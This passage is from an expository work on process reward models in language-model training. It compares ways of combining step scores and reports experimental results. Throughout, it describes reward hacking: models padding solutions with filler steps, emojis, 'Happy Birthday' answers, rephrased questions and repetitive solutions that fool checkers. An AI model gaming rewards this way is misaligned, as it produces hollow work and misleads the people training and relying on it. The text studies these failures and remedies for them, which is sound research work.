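A language model usually works in writing, one step at a time. The simplest training reward depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward model*, a second model, scores every step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language models that carry out long tasks, explains that step scores have become central to training because a single reward at the end gives less information about each step as tasks get longer.

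### Labels and forecasts

Early scorers were trained on human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked labelers to mark each step of a solution as positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if the case was ambiguous. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. These labels mostly concern the step itself, so a correct but pointless step can get a positive label.

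Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labelers with trial runs. A program takes a solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it eight times, and checks the results against the known answer. If six of the eight are right, the step's "soft" score is 0.75. Its "hard" score is 1, because at least one attempt succeeded. Hard scores are lenient, since a step from which the model has only a 10% chance of success still gets a 1 about 57% of the time.

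*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores based on trial runs are action values, which estimate the chance of a right answer if the model takes this step and then continues as usual. That makes them level approval, although no person has judged the steps. The estimates can be rough, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for reducing a handful of trial runs to a single number without recording its uncertainty.

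### What padding earns

Suppose a model starts a problem with a 0.6 chance of solving it. Its first step raises the chance to 0.7, its second raises it to 0.9, and its third gives the right answer, raising it to 1. If each step's score is the chance of success after that step, the solution's total score is 0.7 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.6.

Now suppose the model inserts ten safe lines before the answer, such as "Let us read the question again." The chance of success stays at 0.9, so an accurate scorer gives each line 0.9, and the padded solution collects 11.6. If the model writes an eleventh safe line instead of the answer, it collects 11.5. An extra point for a correct answer brings the short solution to only 3.6. The model therefore repeats the delivery robot's mistake, scoring higher by writing filler even if it never answers.

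In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores, which came from a scorer trained on hard labels. The model learned to write many short, useless steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to write single words and an emoji. The whole solution received a return of 146.42.

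The scorer gave the late steps in that solution low scores, only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score increases a sum. Fifty steps at 0.12 would add 6 points, more than the 5 points that a correct answer was worth in these experiments.

Summing step scores doesn't always ruin training. *Math-Shepherd* also rewarded a model at the end of each step, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with a learned reward for the whole solution raised it to 81.8%. The training used very small updates and a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have kept the model from learning to pad its solutions.

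### The remedies on the same numbers

The table shows the scores that several rules give to the three solutions above and to a fourth, in which the third step is a mistake that lowers the chance of success to 0.2. These scores leave out the separate reward for a correct answer.

| Rule | Short, correct | Padded, correct | Padded, no answer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
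| Average score | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Sum of changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sum of new highs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Scores capped at 0.9, minus 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Lowest score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Averaging the step scores, which *PRPO* (2026) describes as common practice, removes most but not all of the gain from padding. The padded solutions still score slightly higher because their safe lines score above the short solution's average.

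Subtracting the previous step's score from each step's score turns level approval into difference approval. The sum then telescopes, as in potential-based shaping, and each safe line gets a score of 0.

Rewarding only new highs is a variation on this. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a step earns reward only if it makes the model more confident of the correct answer than every earlier step did. Without the comparison to earlier steps, a model could keep earning reward by repeatedly letting its confidence drop to 0.5 and recover, like the bicycle that rode in circles. The drawback is that the rule doesn't penalize a mistake until the final answer turns out wrong.

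Gao and colleagues call their version of capping *Clip*. It subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. Exact optimal advantages are also never positive, but they give the best step exactly 0, which Clip doesn't guarantee. On a hard problem where even the best steps score 0.3, a threshold of 0.9 turns each of those scores into −0.6. Every extra step then lowers the total, so the model has an incentive to stop early, as with the harsh rater.

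Their second method, *Delta*, also subtracts neighboring scores, but in the other direction. Each step receives its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step receives its full score and the last step receives only the reward for the answer. When training adds up the rewards from any step before the last onward, the later step scores cancel, leaving that step's own score and the reward for the answer. Gao and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Delta therefore uses the step scores myopically, even though training still adds up rewards.

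The formula favors a safe line just before the answer. That line would get credit for 0.9 plus the correctness of the answer that follows, while the answer would get credit only for being correct. The formula also subtracts the 0.9 from the previous step's reward, but training doesn't count earlier steps' rewards against the safe line. If the program applies Clip first, with a threshold of 0.9, the safe line's score becomes 0, which removes its extra credit.

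Gao and colleagues compared the methods on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Plus Clip | 30.30% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five training rounds, before performance deteriorated further. The remedies prevented this damage, but the best combination beat training on correct answers alone by less than a point. On six models the combination usually helped slightly, and on one it lowered this measure of accuracy by 0.4 points.

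### Taking the minimum

Developers had long used the lowest step score to choose among finished solutions, since one bad step can spoil an argument. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed that training added up the same scores instead. They changed training so that every step up to the worst one gets credit for the lowest score, and later steps get no credit.

In practice they approximate the minimum with a weighted sum that gives low scores much more weight. Padding can still raise the total. With their settings, the short solution above would get about 0.74 and the padded one 0.82. But the total can never exceed the highest single score, however long the solution is.

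The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models and about 8,000 math problems. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter math model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, the same model reached 49.3%. This was slightly above the 48.3% from training on correct answers alone, and it took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

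The collapse is weaker evidence of double counting than it looks, because this scorer learned from Lightman and colleagues' human labels, so its scores measured whether steps were correct and did not forecast success. Remarks about how to approach a problem scored high, while calculations could be wrong and lose points, so the model learned to talk about problems without solving them. Like the praise of generous TAMER trainers, such scores can reward delay without any forecast. Gao and colleagues' result is closer to double counting because their scorer did learn from forecasts, although the low scores of its late steps show that positive scores from any source are enough to reward delay.

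### Progress as another solver sees it

Setlur and colleagues reward each step for changing the chance of success, and they consider which policy should be used to measure that chance. Scoring steps by their advantage under the model's own policy adds nothing in principle, because standard training on final answers already estimates how much better each step is than the model's usual choice.

They therefore measure progress by the chance that a different solver, which they call the *prover*, would finish correctly. One such prover makes several attempts with the original model and keeps the best. Suppose the model has a 0.2 chance of success after one possible step and 0.4 after another. With four attempts, the prover's chances are 0.59 and 0.87, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.28. With 32 attempts, both chances are almost 1 and the gap nearly disappears.

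A very strong prover can solve the problem whether or not the model has just restated the question, so this filler also gets nearly full marks. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on action values from strong provers, the models learned only to rephrase the question. As with the delivery robot's first overseer, the forecast assumes a good next step that the model being trained never takes.

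In their own method, each step gets credit for the final answer and for the progress made in that step, but not for progress in later steps. This again combines myopic use of approval with ordinary planning for the right answer. They tested it on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with a learned reward for the final answer alone, and training needed about a sixth as much data to reach the same accuracy. The weaker, 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.

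A myopic program is sure to choose the same step by level (the chance of success after the step) as by difference (the change in that chance) only when the steps start from the same point. Setlur and colleagues point out that the choices may differ in a search that keeps a few unfinished solutions. A program that compares only levels would choose a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.80 over one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.70.

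### Long tasks with tools

Language models increasingly shop, browse and operate software, where each step is an action that they can often undo, for example by pressing the back button after a wrong click. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that marking such steps right or wrong makes little sense. They trained a scorer to predict each action's chance of leading to success and the change in that chance from one action to the next. They used it mainly for search, which compares scores without adding them up. In the widest search on an online shopping task, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 76.0% of the time with this scorer and 54.5% with one trained only on the chance of success. Training on the changes can therefore help for reasons unrelated to double counting.

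*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding an agent at each step for its total progress so far with rewarding it for the change in progress. The agent answers questions about a series of images by collecting evidence with tools, and a program checks which parts of the task it has completed. Suppose the task has five equal parts and allows 20 actions. If the agent completes one part on its fifth action, a reward for total progress pays 0.2 on that action and on each of the next 15, for a total of 3.2. A reward for the change pays 0.2 once. If the agent then loses the evidence and finds it again, the two changes cancel, and the agent still loses points for any errors along the way.

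On 500 tasks, rewarding changes in the score raised the rate of full completion by 3.2 percentage points, a small gap compared with the collapses in math training. The limit on actions may partly explain why the gap is small, since it kept the agent from collecting reward indefinitely. Also, unlike level approval, the score measures finished work, so adding it up repeatedly counts past progress rather than future progress.

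Rewards for changes in score don't always cancel when an agent returns to where it started. *3SPO* (2026) rewards an agent for moving to states that a scorer rates closer to success, but multiplies each change in score by a weight that is small when the agent leaves a rarely visited state. An agent that moves from a familiar state to a better, unfamiliar one gains nearly the full amount, and loses little when it returns. The loop briefly yields a net reward, until the agent has visited both states often enough for the weights to even out.

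### When the scorer is wrong

Taking the minimum delayed the failures in Cheng and colleagues' experiments but did not prevent them. When they trained on step scores alone, the model eventually began to hack the reward, at training step 270 in one run, by answering math problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without any information that nothing would follow. Such a response has no series of scores to add up, so a better way of combining scores can't fix the problem.

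Developers of math models can check the final answer, a remedy Hugh lacked when he rated Arthur's letters. When Cheng and colleagues supplied known answers for a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average result rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. But in another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

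Step scores can also mislead a model when training doesn't add them up. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A language model judged every turn, and training compared each turn's score with those of other attempts at the same turn, so an extra turn brought no automatic gain. The judge's scores still rose while the quality of the finished work fell, as the table shows for the trained models.

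| Training reward | Overall score | Average turns | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished edit only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Plus turn scores throughout | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Plus turn scores early in training | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

The turn scores encouraged the model to look at more footage and reason longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model overdid these useful habits and ran out of turns. If so, the judge's approval reflected too little foresight, because it favored one more inspection without allowing for the turns the model still needed to finish.

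Scores based on later results have the opposite weakness, since a good step can precede a bad outcome by chance. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of a step's score when the differences between outcomes seem to come mostly from what happened after the step. Zhao and colleagues instead phased out the turn scores between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates, which kept most of the early benefit. They could do this because they had a separate grade for the finished edit to use as the only reward from then on.
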